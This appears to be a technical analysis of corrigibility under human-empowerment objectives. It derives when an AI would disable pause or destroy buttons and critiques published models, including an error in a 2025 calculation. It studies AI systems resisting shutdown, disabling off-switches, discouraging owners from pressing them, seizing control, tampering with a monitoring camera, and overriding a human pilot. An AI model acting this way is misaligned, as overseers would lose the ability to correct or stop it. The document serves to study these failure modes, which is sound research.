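$$\max_{p(\pi^{H}_t)} I\left(\pi^{H}_t;\,\pi^{AI}_n\right)$$

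In its toy example, a human and an AI choose whether to paint a room red or blue, and the human can reprogram the AI through a terminal. The AI gets the minimum score if it disables the terminal at the start or always forces one colour. A robot that copies a person's movements under a fixed rule would also score poorly, despite its high transfer empowerment, because the person never changes the rule. A plain off-switch scores at most 1 bit on this measure, because it lets the human choose only between the AI's present policy and doing nothing.

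The measure is still a poor guide to whether the human gets what they asked for. The score can be high for an AI that adopts the opposite of every instruction, or even for one that kills the human just before making the requested change. The proposal describes the measure as "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against".

### Having the switch and pressing it

The human term rewards the AI for leaving its owner a working switch but usually counts a press as a loss, so the objective is best met when the switch always works and nobody presses it. Suppose the owner has eight outcomes with the robot running and two without it, so $y=3$, $x=1$ and $d=2$. If an enabled destroy button adds a full bit, as in Heitzig and Potham's model, the owner has 4 bits before pressing it and 1 bit after. The owner loses the 2 bits that depended on the robot and the bit that came from the button. In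 the same model, a pause removes only the 2 bits, because the owner keeps the button and can restart the robot.

Pressing the off-switch can lower the owner's measured power even when the robot is a nuisance. Suppose a faulty robot blocks the stairs, so the owner can reach only two outcomes while it is on and eight others once it is off. While the switch works, the owner can reach all ten, which is 3.32 bits. After a press that destroys the robot, they can reach eight, which is 3 bits. An irreversible choice can remove outcomes from this count but never add any. The loss is small, and without a working switch the owner would have only 1 bit. The switch therefore adds 2.32 bits, which still gives the robot a strong reason to leave it enabled. With Heitzig and Potham's additive figures, the same press raises the owner's power from 2 bits to 3.

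The agent in the cliff example wants to be able to jump and also decides whether to jump. With an off-switch, the AI values the option but the human decides whether to use it. Salge and Polani add that an agent with imperfect control of its movements stays a little back from the edge because it might fall by accident. An AI that expects unwanted presses has a similar reason to put the switch out of easy reach.

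The robot could also leave the switch alone and discourage people from pressing it. Goal-based power depends on what the owner could achieve if they wanted the robot off, whether or not they do. If the robot persuades its owner that it is indispensable, the owner is less likely to press the switch, but the switch still adds just as much to the owner's measured power. Heitzig and Potham list strategic manipulation of human beliefs among the possible side effects of their objective.

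### Choices that reduce a person's own power

Pressing a destroy button is one of many ways people deliberately give up options. Tourists shut themselves in a submarine for a deep-sea trip, and protesters chain themselves to trees. Critics of making human empowerment an AI's main objective argue that the AI would obstruct such choices, because they reduce the power it is meant to increase.

An experiment with a lunar-lander video game gives the critics some support. In 2020 Du and colleagues trained an AI copilot whose reward combined the game's score with a proxy for the human pilot's empowerment. The proxy was how widely the final states vary when someone acts at random, which is easier to compute than channel capacity. When the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft close to the ground has fewer places to go.

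Supporters of the objective reply that the copilot did help at lower weights, and that the game is too short to be a fair test. In a longer game, with limited fuel and years of work to do on the surface, landing safely would keep options open. They also argue that power is useful for almost any long-term goal, so an AI that increases people's power helps them whatever they want. Increasing power would then conflict mostly with short-term pleasures, which a separate model of human values could cover. Much of what looks like spending power is also exchanging one form of it for another, as when a holiday turns money into friendships. Finally, they argue that an AI that truly empowered people would give them power over itself, so nobody would have to bargain with it.

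These replies are less convincing for an off-switch than for a holiday. Someone who destroys a robot may receive nothing in return that the measure counts. The promise of power over the AI holds only if the calculation includes how the AI would respond when people used that power. People need an off-switch largely because the AI's objective might be wrong, which weakens the supporters' reply that being able to correct an AI matters only if its objective is wrong.

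The two sides disagree most sharply about a person who wants to die. Supporters accept that the AI would stop the person from dying, and think it should. They argue that most suicidal people would rather be free of their suffering than dead, and that their earlier selves would want someone to intervene. Critics answer that assisted dying is legal in several countries and can be the right choice. They also say that if people have to overpower the AI or negotiate with it over this decision, they will probably have to do so over smaller losses of power too.

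Another response is to change the definition, on the grounds that power a person can never use isn't really power. Goal-based power under the AI's actual policy does this. It scores the AI on how well people could achieve each of many possible goals if they had them, so blocking a choice lowers the score. How strongly this discourages the AI from blocking the off-switch still depends on the list of goals. If "robot off" is one goal alongside a hundred others, blocking the off-switch lowers measured human power by only 0.014 bits.

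## When the human term outweighs the self-term, and how the time horizon changes the answer

An AI that maximises both terms gets credit for the switch value $b$ at every step that the off-switch works. When someone uses the switch, the AI loses credit for the human's dependence on it, $d$, and for its own empowerment. The model below, which doesn't come from a published paper, is a simplified comparison of this gain with this loss. It covers one person and one button, and assumes that bits of power at different times can be added.

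### Deriving the two conditions

Let the AI have $e$ bits of empowerment while it runs. It maximises the discounted sum of $w_h$ times the human's power plus $w_r$ times its own empowerment. Only the ratio of the weights affects its choices, so let $r=w_r/w_h$ and divide everything by $w_h$. A step with the AI running and the button disabled is worth $y+re$. A working button raises this to $y+b+re$. After the AI is destroyed, each step is worth $x$, because the human has $x$ bits and the AI has none.

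The AI can disable the button for good, at no cost, or leave it alone. If it disables the button, it gets $y+re$ at every step:

$$V_{\text{disable}}=\frac{y+re}{1-\gamma}$$

If it leaves a destroy button working, the human presses it with probability $q$ at each step, and everything after the press is worth $x$ per step:

$$V_{\text{keep}}=y+b+re+\gamma\left[(1-q)\,V_{\text{keep}}+q\,\frac{x}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

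Solving the second equation for $V_{\text{keep}}$ and requiring it to exceed $V_{\text{disable}}$ gives the condition for a destroy button, with $d=y-x$:

$$b\,(1-\gamma)>\gamma q\,(d+re)$$

With a pause button, the human keeps $b$ even while the AI is off. Let $p$ be the probability that the AI is off at any later step, which is also the long-run share of time it spends paused. Each later step then loses $p(d+re)$ on average, while every step gains $b$. Over the whole future, the gain is $b/(1-\gamma)$ and the loss is $\gamma p(d+re)/(1-\gamma)$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ cancels:

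$$b>\gamma p\,(d+re)$$

With $b=1$, no self-term and large amounts of power, the non-linear model that Heitzig and Potham published gives approximately the same pause condition.

### How each term affects the choice

The self-term enters both conditions only through $re$, which adds to $d$. An AI with 3 bits of empowerment and $r=0.1$ therefore treats the switch as if the human depended on it by another 0.3 bits. The dungeon companion's weights, 0.2 for itself and 0.5 for the player, give $r=0.4$, so the same 3 bits of empowerment would add 1.2 bits.

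Raising the human's weight shrinks this addition but does not change $d$. With $r=0$, the destroy condition becomes $b(1-\gamma)>\gamma qd$, and the AI can still have a reason to disable the button. If the person depends heavily on the AI, removing the self-term makes little difference. At $d=5$, $b=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it raises the highest press probability the AI tolerates only from 0.19% to 0.20%. At $d=0$, it removes the limit altogether.

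The switch value is the only thing on the left that favours the human's control. If $b$ is zero, the AI disables the button whenever $d+re$ is positive and there is any chance of a press. This agrees with a theorem in Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). As Thorstad explains it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the theorem covers agents that care about the results of a press but not about whether someone has tampered with the button. Such an agent tries to prevent a press whenever it prefers to stay on. The human term can avoid this because disabling the button lowers the human's power at once, even if no one would have pressed it.

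When $d$ is negative, the human is better off without the AI. The faulty robot that blocks the stairs leaves its owner two outcomes while it runs and eight once it is off, so $y=1$, $x=3$ and $d=-2$. With $re=0.3$, the bracket is $-1.7$, and both conditions hold however often the owner presses. The robot would have an incentive to avoid frequent presses only if $re$ exceeded 2, which at $e=3$ means an $r$ above 0.67.

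A strongly negative $d$ creates a different problem. With $b=1$, the faulty robot's objective is worth 2.3 per step while it runs with a working switch and 3 per step after its destruction, so it would press the destroy button itself if it could. Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem rules this out, since a well-designed agent should neither prevent a press nor cause one. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a press, arguing that it need not be bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

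Both conditions assume that the AI gives the human's empowerment a positive weight. An AI with the equal and opposite weights that Guckelsberger and colleagues gave their enemy character would subtract $b$. It would leave a destroy button working only if being destroyed reduced the player's empowerment by more bits than its own.

### How many presses the AI tolerates

The table gives the highest $q$ and $p$ at which the AI leaves each button working, for $b=1$, $e=3$ and $r=0.1$. A loss of 5 bits means the person can reach 32 times as many outcomes with the AI as without it.

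| Loss from the AI's absence ($d$) | Discount factor ($\gamma$) | Highest $q$ (destroy) | Highest $p$ (pause) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.9 | 37% | no limit |
| 0 bits | 0.99 | 3.4% | no limit |
| 0 bits | 0.999 | 0.33% | no limit |
| 5 bits | 0.9 | 2.1% | 21% |
| 5 bits | 0.99 | 0.19% | 19% |
| 5 bits | 0.999 | 0.019% | 19% |

If one step is a day, the robot with $d=5$ and $\gamma=0.99$ leaves its destroy button alone only if it expects its owner to press it less than about once every 17 months. At $\gamma=0.999$, the limit is about once every 14 years. The same robot accepts being off for about ten weeks a year if its owner can restart it.

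These limits assume that the switch adds a full bit. If "off" counts as one extra outcome beside a hundred others, $b$ is only 0.014. At $d=5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the highest $q$ then falls to 0.0027%, or about one press in a hundred years of daily steps. The pause limit falls to 0.27%, or about one day a year. So how the designer counts outcomes can matter more than the self-term does.

Dependence on the AI can reduce the protection in a second way, because a large $d$ can also lower $b$. If everything the robot helps with depends on the robot staying on, $b=\log_2(1+2^{-d})$, which is 0.044 bits at $d=5$. The highest $q$ is then 0.0085%, and the pause limit is 0.85%, or three days a year.

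In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) does a similar calculation for an AI with no human term. At each step, there is a fixed probability that humans shut it down permanently. The AI can end that risk by seizing control, but it then forfeits one step's reward and possibly a further one-off amount. At $\gamma=0.99$ and a 1% risk, the AI would give up as much as about 49 steps' worth of reward to remove the off-switch. At the same discount factor and risk, an AI with the human term, $r=0.1$ and an owner who doesn't depend on it would leave a destroy button working, because 1% is below its limit of 3.4%.

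### Why a long horizon endangers the permanent switch

The gain from a destroy button lasts only until someone presses it. If the owner presses with a probability of 1% per step, the button adds its bit for 100 steps on average, so its total value can never exceed 100 bits, however patient the AI is. The loss after the press goes on forever. With $d=5$ and $re=0.3$, the two amounts compare as follows:

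| | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain from keeping the destroy button | 50 | 91 |
| Total expected loss from later presses | 264 | 4,818 |

With a pause button, gain and loss both continue throughout the AI's time horizon, so a longer horizon increases both by almost the same factor. The pause limit falls slightly, from 21% at $\gamma=0.9$ to 19% at $\gamma=0.999$, only because the first pause can't begin before the next step.

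The destroy condition can also be written as $b>(d+re)\times\gamma q/(1-\gamma)$. If we take the AI's horizon to be $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, the last factor is roughly the number of presses that would fall within it. A horizon ten times longer contains ten times as many chances of destruction, so the AI tolerates only a tenth of the press probability at each step.

Several published results show the same effect of patience. Thornley proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate a shutdown button. In the figures above, the AI would give up as much as 213 bits to disable the button at $\gamma=0.99$ and 4,727 at $\gamma=0.999$. Saklakov finds that with a 1% risk and no extra loss, seizing control is worthwhile only for agents with a discount factor above about 0.91. In Krakovna and Kramar's extension of the power-seeking theorems, *Power-seeking can be probable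 and predictive for trained agents* (2023), a higher discount factor increases the share of goals compatible with an agent's training that lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

Permanence matters in a similar way in the theorems about agents with arbitrary goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad says these agents avoid shutdown because it is a state that can lead only to itself, which removes all further options. Destruction is such a state, but a pause that the human can end is not.

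The factor $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which sets the limit on $q$, also appears in a quite different example. In the 2025 version of their work, Heitzig and Potham consider whether their AI would give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Owning the pill adds an option, as owning a destroy button does, and taking it removes nearly all the person's power for good. When the person has many other options, the AI provides the pill only if the probability of their taking it is below about

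$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{v}{x^2}$$

Here $x$ is the effective number of goals the person can attain while awake, and $v$, which is less than 1, is what the pill adds to that number. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $x=100$, the limit is less than one in a million per step. The example has no self-term and the AI stays on, so the AI is reluctant only because the human's loss is permanent.

### Slow restarts and replacements

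Many real shutdowns fall between a pause and destruction. A robot may need a technician before it can run again, or its owner may scrap it and wait for a new one. Suppose that after each press the same AI returns with probability $\rho$ per step, so that it stays off for $1/\rho$ steps on average, and that the owner gets no credit for the switch in the meantime. The condition becomes

$$b\,\bigl(1-\gamma(1-\rho)\bigr)>\gamma q\,(d+re)$$

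With $\rho=0$ this is the destroy condition. With $\rho=1$ it has the form of the pause condition, since the factor on the left is then 1. For $b=1$, $d=5$ and $re=0.3$, the highest tolerated press probabilities are:

| Average time until restart | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 100 steps | 0.38% | 0.21% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.21% | 0.038% |
| Never | 0.19% | 0.019% |

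For an AI with $\gamma=0.99$, whose horizon is about 100 steps, a restart after 1,000 steps is worth little more than no restart. The more patient AI still gains something from it. A quick restart protects the switch for both AIs and makes the discount factor almost irrelevant. Spare parts and a saved copy of the robot's software could therefore protect the switch more than a modest cut in $r$ would.

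A replacement that does the same work restores the owner's power but not the old robot's empowerment. Suppose a replacement arrives after ten steps on average, has its own working switch, and faces the same press probability. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $r=0.1$, the old robot tolerates a $q$ of up to 1.7%, compared with 2.1% if the old robot itself would return. With the dungeon companion's ratio of 0.4, the limits are 0.9% with a replacement and 1.8% if the old robot would return.

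A long horizon can even favour shutdown if the replacement is better than the original. With the same ten-step wait and no later presses, an AI with $\gamma=0.99$ and no self-term prefers to be replaced if its successor would give the owner at least 0.61 bits more per step. At $\gamma=0.999$, 0.06 bits is enough, because the improvement lasts long after the wait ends. With a self-term of $re=0.3$, the thresholds rise to 0.94 and 0.36 bits. However long the horizon, the successor must add more than 0.3 bits per step to make up for the self-term.

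Experiments on language models, none of which had an explicit empowerment objective, hint that replacement can matter in practice. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models got around a script that would have shut them down partway through a set of maths problems. A team at Google DeepMind then tried clearer instructions on three leading models. The resistance disappeared when the team told the models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. It also disappeared when the team only explained how to comply, so the models may have been responding to clarity more than to the prospect of a successor.

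### A short lookahead as a partial remedy

Since patience weakens the protection of a destroy button, designers could make the AI less patient. At $\gamma=0$ it considers only the present step, and both conditions reduce to $b>0$, so any positive switch value is enough. A strict cut-off has a similar effect to discounting. An AI that counts the present step and the next nine equally, and ignores everything later, tolerates a $q$ of about 3.9% at $d=5$, compared with 2.1% at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.19% at $\gamma=0.99$.

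However, a moderately short horizon protects the switch mainly while a press is unlikely. When the owner is already reaching for the destroy button, the probability of a press at the next step is close to 1. Setting $q=1$ in the destroy condition gives

$$\gamma<\frac{b}{b+d+re}$$

At $d=5$, the AI would leave the button working at that moment only if the discount factor $\gamma$ were below 0.16. Even at $d=0$, $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.77. A shorter horizon also has little effect on the pause button. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises that button's limit at $d=5$ only from 19% to 21%.

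Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of the remedy at Google DeepMind in *MONA*. Their method trains an agent to maximise only its immediate reward ($\gamma=0$). To keep the agent useful, they include in that reward an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer judges before seeing the outcome, so training gives the agent no incentive to set up a later gain that the overseer wouldn't foresee.

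One of the three environments used to test MONA, a short-sighted training method, resembles tampering with an off-switch. An agent in a grid world earns reward for moving a block while a camera monitors it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error on its total reward, produced an agent that first blocked the camera's view and then scored twice. The agent trained with MONA scored with one block and left the camera alone. This result supports short-sighted training as a way to prevent plans in which an early act of tampering earns reward later. MONA helps less when disabling the switch brings reward at once, because it doesn't prevent bad behaviour that takes a single step. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement.

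With an empowerment objective, the overseer's forecast could bring the problem back. An overseer who thought the owner would be helpless without the robot might approve of disabling the destroy button. However, a person would then have made the long-term judgement, and the AI could not benefit from a plan that this person failed to understand.

Short horizons also make an AI less capable. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that shortening the horizon naively could leave agents unable to plan for the long term, which many uses require. Farquhar and colleagues describe a trade-off between the chance of finding excellent new strategies and the strength of the evidence that an agent's actions are beneficial. Because the risks from the systems of early 2025 were limited, they did not recommend training those systems with MONA.

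*Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) shows that no fixed lookahead is always long enough for a planner that ranks actions only by their costs and the observations it expects within that lookahead. However many steps the planner looks ahead, there is a task in which it must first build something that takes one step more, so starting brings no benefit within the lookahead. A planner can escape this limit if its score rewards future capabilities separately. But the self-term is roughly that kind of reward, so adding it to compensate for a short lookahead would bring back some of the pressure against shutdown.

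A short lookahead chosen to save computing can also be temporary. Heitzig and Potham describe cutting off their own calculation in this way and show that the error shrinks exponentially as the cut-off moves further into the future. Engineers with faster computers would have good reason to lengthen the lookahead, and could weaken the switch's protection without changing the objective.

An AI that expects to break down also has a shorter effective horizon, so it has less to lose from being destroyed. If it fails permanently with probability $\delta$ per step, the destroy condition applies with $\gamma(1-\delta)$ in place of $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.999$ and $d=5$, a 1% chance of breakdown per step raises the highest $q$ from 0.019% to 0.21%.

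### The human's discounting and the AI's

The $\gamma$ in these conditions is the AI's discount factor, which sets how much weight the AI gives the human's power next year relative to their power now. It is separate from $\gamma_h$, the human's discount factor in goal-based power. Heitzig and Potham set both to 0.99 in their 2025 experiments, but the two affect the off-switch differently.

A lower $\gamma_h$ can increase the human's measured dependence on the AI. Suppose the robot makes every goal attainable in five steps, while its owner would need fifty steps alone. The owner can reach the same goals either way, so $d$ comes entirely from the delay:

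$$d=\zeta\,(50-5)\log_2\frac{1}{\gamma_h}$$

With $\zeta=2$, this is 1.3 bits at $\gamma_h=0.99$ and 13.7 bits at $\gamma_h=0.9$. If the switch adds 1 bit and the AI's own discount factor stays at 0.99, this drop in $\gamma_h$ lowers the largest share of paused time the AI tolerates from 63% to 7%. A lower $\gamma_h$ can also reduce the value of the switch. The switch that takes twenty steps to reach adds 0.74 bits at $\gamma_h=0.99$ but only 0.02 at $\gamma_h=0.9$. A designer who lowered both discount factors to make the AI short-sighted could therefore undo much of the benefit.

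Another mismatch arises if the AI's calculation ends before the consequences for the human do. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse agents that must stop when their resources run out. In one example, an assistant has one reply left and the user has 10 points of goodwill remaining. A moderately detailed reply is worth 7 points on average and a very detailed one 4.5, because the very detailed reply has a 5% chance of losing 100 points. But the conversation ends when goodwill reaches zero, so the assistant can lose no more than 10. It therefore values the moderate reply at 8 points and the very detailed one at 9, and chooses the very detailed reply, which is worse for the user.

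The same kind of accounting error would make an AI less willing to accept an off-switch. Programs often count nothing after shutdown. If the household robot's objective did this, the robot would score its owner's power after destruction as zero, although the owner still had $x$ bits. With $y=8$ and $x=3$, the robot would act as though $d$ were 8 instead of 5, and the highest $q$ it tolerated at $\gamma=0.99$ would fall from 0.19% to 0.12%.

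## Heitzig and Potham's model of a pause button and a destroy button

Heitzig and Potham give the fullest published analysis of an off-switch under an empowerment objective. Their robot's objective has a human term and no self-term, so it does not reward the robot's own influence. They conclude that the robot will usually let a person pause it but usually prevent its own destruction. The additive conditions above treat every bit of power alike, but in this model a step on which the human has little power lowers the robot's score more than a step with plenty of power raises it.

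### The six states

The model has one human and one robot. The human's power from everything except the buttons is $y$ while the robot is running and a smaller amount, $x$, while it is paused or destroyed. Each working button adds 1 to the human's power.

| State | What the robot can do | What the human can do | Human's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, both buttons disabled | Enable the pause button or both | Nothing | $y$ |
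| Running, pause button enabled | Disable it, or enable the destroy button too | Pause | $y+1$ |
| Running, both enabled | Disable the destroy button or both | Pause or destroy | $y+2$ |
| Paused, pause button enabled | Nothing | Restart | $x+1$ |
| Paused, both enabled | Nothing | Restart or destroy | $x+2$ |
| Destroyed | Nothing | Nothing | $x$ |

The human moves first. A running robot can change the buttons only on a step when the human hasn't pressed one, and a paused robot can't change them at all. So the robot can't undo a press and can only resist beforehand.

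As before, $p$ and $q$ are the robot's estimates of the probabilities of being paused and destroyed, respectively, at each step. In the equations, $p$ is also the probability that a paused robot stays paused, as if the human decided again at each step whether it should be on.

### What each policy is worth

The proof gives each step the score $u(z)=-z^{\alpha}$, where $z$ is the human's power in that state and $\alpha$ is a negative number. Scores closer to zero are better. With $\alpha=-1$, a power of 100 scores −0.01, a power of 50 scores −0.02 and a power of 25 scores −0.04. Going from 50 to 100 gains 0.01, but going from 50 to 25 loses 0.02, so the robot tries hardest to avoid the steps on which the human has the least power. The exponent is $\alpha=-\xi\eta$, where the designer sets both $\xi$ and $\eta$. The first controls how strongly the objective favours the least powerful people,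 and the second controls how strongly it favours an even level of power over time.

If disabling a button is the robot's best choice once, it stays the best choice, because the robot faces the same situation again at the next step. That leaves three policies to compare. $W_0$ is the discounted total score if the robot keeps both buttons disabled, $W_1$ if it enables only the pause button, and $W_2$ if it enables both:

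$$W_0=\frac{u(y)}{1-\gamma}$$

$$W_1=\frac{(1-\gamma p)\,u(y+1)+\gamma p\,u(x+1)}{1-\gamma}$$

$$W_2=\frac{(1-\gamma p)\,u(y+2)+\gamma p\,u(x+2)+\gamma q\,\dfrac{u(x)}{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma+\gamma q}$$

In $W_1$, the robot is running now and is off at each later step with probability $p$, so paused steps make up a share $\gamma p$ of the discounted future. In $W_2$, the fraction $u(x)/(1-\gamma)$ is the value of all steps after destruction. The denominator is larger because the period with working buttons can end at any step.

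With $y=100$, $x=90$, $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha=-1$, and a human who pauses the robot 5% of the time and has a 1% chance per step of destroying it, $W_0=-1$, $W_1\approx-0.995$ and $W_2\approx-1.048$. The robot does best with only the pause button enabled, though by a narrow margin.

### The two conditions

With $\alpha=-1$, the robot prefers a working pause button to no buttons if

$$\frac{1-\gamma p}{y+1}+\frac{\gamma p}{x+1}<\frac1y$$

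Writing $d$ for $y-x$ and collecting the terms in $\gamma p$ gives

$$\gamma p<\frac{x+1}{y\,d}$$

Heitzig and Potham give a simpler approximation, $\gamma p\,d<1$, for large $x$ and $y$. Over a short stretch the scoring curve is almost straight, so each unit of power counts about the same whatever $\alpha$ is. The button then adds 1 at every step, and the paused steps subtract $\gamma p\,d$. This is the additive pause condition again, with a switch value of 1 and no self-term. The approximation also requires $d$ to be small compared with $x$, which is not the case when the human depends heavily on the robot.

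For the destroy button, the relevant comparison is usually with a robot that already allows pausing. Under the same approximation, the robot enables the destroy button as well if

$$1-\gamma>\gamma q\,\bigl(1+d\,(1-\gamma p)\bigr)$$

When the human destroys the robot, they lose its help on the steps when they would not have paused it, and also the unit that the pause button was adding. Because of that lost unit, there is a limit on how often the human can destroy the robot before it prefers to disable the destroy button, even if it gives the human no help ($d=0$). At $\gamma=0.99$, that limit is about 1% per step. The additive model, with a single button and no self-term, set no limit at $d=0$.

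When $y=100$, $x=90$ and pauses are rare, the highest $q$ under the exact equations is about 0.08%. If each step is one day, that is about one press every three and a half years.

### Pausing allowed, destruction prevented

Heitzig and Potham report that for most combinations of $p$, $q$, $x$ and $y$, the robot disables the destroy button, and it enables the pause button unless the human presses too often or depends on it too much. In their runs with $y=100$, $x=90$, $\gamma=0.99$ and varying $p$ and $q$, the robot enabled only the pause button when $q$ was more than negligible and $p$ was below about 1/11. The exact condition with $\alpha=-1$ gives a limit on $p$ of 9.2%.

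"Most combinations" refers to the number of settings that lead to this behaviour, not their likelihood. The proof also covers some extreme settings. If the human will hardly ever press either button within the robot's horizon, both stay enabled. If the human pauses the robot at nearly every step, and its help is worth at least the one unit that the pause button adds, the robot disables both buttons. It then takes the switch away from someone who almost always wants it off, because the objective counts the power they would have if it were running, even though they have shown little interest in using that power.

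A very patient robot doesn't enable the destroy button but, as in the additive model, patience doesn't protect the pause button. If the pause condition fails, as it does with $y=100$, $x=20$ and $p=1\%$, the robot disables the pause button however patient it is. The proof's claim that a very patient robot enables only the pause button therefore also requires the pause condition.

The case with $x=90$ is mild because the human keeps 90% of their power without the robot. When $x$ falls to 50, the highest $p$ drops from 9.2% to 1.0%, and at $x=10$ it is 0.12%. If each step is a day, the robot at $x=10$ accepts being off for about one day in two years. The approximation $\gamma p\,d<1$ gives 10%, 2.0% and 1.1% for the three cases, so at $x=10$ it overstates the robot's tolerance about ninefold. The approximation depends only on the size of the loss, whereas the full objective also depends on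 how little power the human has left.

Heitzig and Potham say that a robot pursuing their objective might refuse to be destroyed and might sometimes refuse to be paused. They argue that it isn't clear whether these refusals are undesirable, since the robot would refuse only when doing so increases human power as the objective measures it. But they also expect the measure to miss some important aspects of power, and the robot would use that measure to decide whether the person may have an off-switch.

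### A missing term in the 2025 calculation

Heitzig and Potham reported a more reassuring figure in the 2025 version of the work. For $y=100$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $p=q=1\%$, the robot would disable both buttons only if $x$ were about 1 or less. They concluded that the robot has an incentive to do so only if the human's power without the robot is very small.

Under the 2026 equations, that threshold is near 49. At $x=20$, for example, $W_0=-1$, $W_1\approx-1.03$ and $W_2\approx-3.0$, so the robot does best to disable both buttons, although the human would keep a fifth of their power without the robot.

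The gap comes from a term missing from the 2025 formula, which takes the lower of two thresholds for $x$. The threshold for preferring the pause button alone to no buttons is 49, which agrees with the 2026 paper. The threshold for preferring both buttons to none is 1.35, which produces the reported figure. The formula for this second threshold includes what happens after the human destroys a paused robot, but omits everything that happens after the human destroys a running one. Since all scores are negative, omitting part of the future has the same effect as giving it a perfect score of zero. At $x=20$, the omission raises $W_2$ from −3.0 to −0.54, so enabling both buttons looks better than disabling them. Restoring the missing term raises the threshold for preferring both buttons to none from 1.35 to 98.

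The 2026 paper's equations contain the term, and the paper doesn't repeat the figure. The 2025 results about enabling both buttons are consistent with the newer equations. At $q=1\%$, enabling both is never the best policy while the robot is of any help, and at $q=0.1\%$, it is best only if $x$ is above about 92. The general ranking of the two buttons therefore stays the same, but the newer equations change how much a person must depend on the robot before it takes away the pause button as well. In this example, the robot does so once its absence would reduce the person's power by a little more than half.

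### Options or bits

A second difficulty is that the 2026 paper's units don't match the formulas in its proof. In the 2025 version, $x$ and $y$ are effective numbers of goals that the human can attain, so $y+1$ means one more option. The 2026 paper calls the same quantities bits, and one more bit means twice as many options. That reading fits the paper's goals, because they combine each state of the buttons with everything else the human might want. But in the proof, a human with $y$ bits contributes $-y^{\alpha}$ per step, which is the form for counting options. Under the paper's own definition of the objective, the contribution should be $-2^{\alpha y}$.

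Putting bits into the objective changes the pause condition. Take $\alpha=-1$ and set the score of a running robot with no buttons to −1. A working pause button doubles the human's options, so the score improves to $-\tfrac12$. While the robot is paused, the human has $d$ bits less than that, and the score is $-2^d/2$. The robot enables the button if

$$\tfrac12\bigl(1-\gamma p+\gamma p\,2^{d}\bigr)<1$$

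which simplifies to

$$\gamma p\,(2^{d}-1)<1$$

On the same scale, enabling the destroy button too improves the score from $-\tfrac12$ to $-\tfrac14$, while destruction lowers it to $-2^{d}$. If pauses are very rare, the robot enables both when

$$\gamma q\,\bigl(2^{d}-\tfrac12\bigr)<\tfrac14\,(1-\gamma)$$

The table compares the two readings for a human who has 100 options while the robot is running, at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=-1$. The limits on $q$ assume that the human almost never pauses the robot.

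| Options without the robot | Highest $p$, button adds one option | Highest $p$, button adds one bit | Highest $q$, button adds one option | Highest $q$, button adds one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9.2% | no limit | 0.081% | 0.41% |
| 50 | 1.0% | no limit | 0.0097% | 0.17% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 11% | 0.0011% | 0.027% |
| 1 | 0.020% | 1.0% | 0.0001% | 0.0025% |

If a person would have 10 options left without the robot, the robot accepts being off for either one day in two years or about 40 days a year, depending on the reading. The limits on pausing in that row differ by a factor of nearly 100 because one option is such a small part of 100. But under both readings, the robot disables the destroy button at a much lower press probability than the pause button, so the claim that it prefers pausing to destruction is more secure than any particular number.

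In the bottom row, if each button adds a full bit and $p=q=1\%$, the robot disables both buttons only when the human would have about one option left out of 100. The 2025 paper gives the same figure, but this is a coincidence, because that paper counts options and reaches the figure only through the missing term.

If we read the numbers in the published example literally as bits, the result moves in the other direction. A human with 100 bits when the robot is running and 90 when it isn't can attain 1,024 times as many goals with its help. The highest $p$ then falls from 9.2% to 0.1%. So the same numbers could describe a robot that increases its owner's options by a ninth or one that multiplies them a thousandfold, and the off-switch is far less secure with the second.

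The exponent has a large effect once power is in bits. Writing $a$ for $-\alpha$, the general pause condition is

$$\gamma p<\frac{2^{a}-1}{2^{ad}-1}$$

Suppose the human loses 5 bits while the robot is off. As $a$ approaches zero, the condition becomes the additive one, and the robot accepts being off at most 20% of the time. This limit falls to 3.3% at $a=1$ and 0.3% at $a=2$. The settings in the 2025 experiments, $\xi=1$ and $\eta=1.1$, correspond to $a=1.1$ and a limit of 2.6%. Heitzig and Potham chose this kind of curve to stop the robot from sacrificing people with little power, or from trading a person's power at one time for more at another. But a person who switches off a helpful robot loses power, so the same curve heavily penalizes letting them do it.

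### What the model leaves out

The model has no state in which only the destroy button works, although a real designer could fit either button without the other. A robot that would accept one button may therefore have to accept or refuse both together. With $y=100$ and $x=90$ in the option-counting version, the robot disables a lone pause button once $p$ exceeds 9.2%. But if it is sure that nobody will press the destroy button, it enables both buttons at any $p$ up to about 19%, because the unused destroy button adds a second unit of power.

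Pauses in the model are also very short. Because $p$ is the chance that a paused robot stays paused, a human who uses the button 1% of the time leaves the robot off for barely more than one step on average. Slower restarts lower the robot's tolerance. If the chance of a press is $a_p$ per step and the chance of a restart is $\rho$, the paused share of the discounted future is

$$f=\frac{\gamma a_p}{1-\gamma+\gamma(a_p+\rho)}$$

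and $f$ takes the place of $\gamma p$ in the pause condition. In the published example, the limit on $f$ is 9.1%. A human who presses the button 1% of the time keeps it only if the pauses last no more than about 11 steps on average. With pauses of 100 steps, $f$ would be 33%, and the robot would disable the button.

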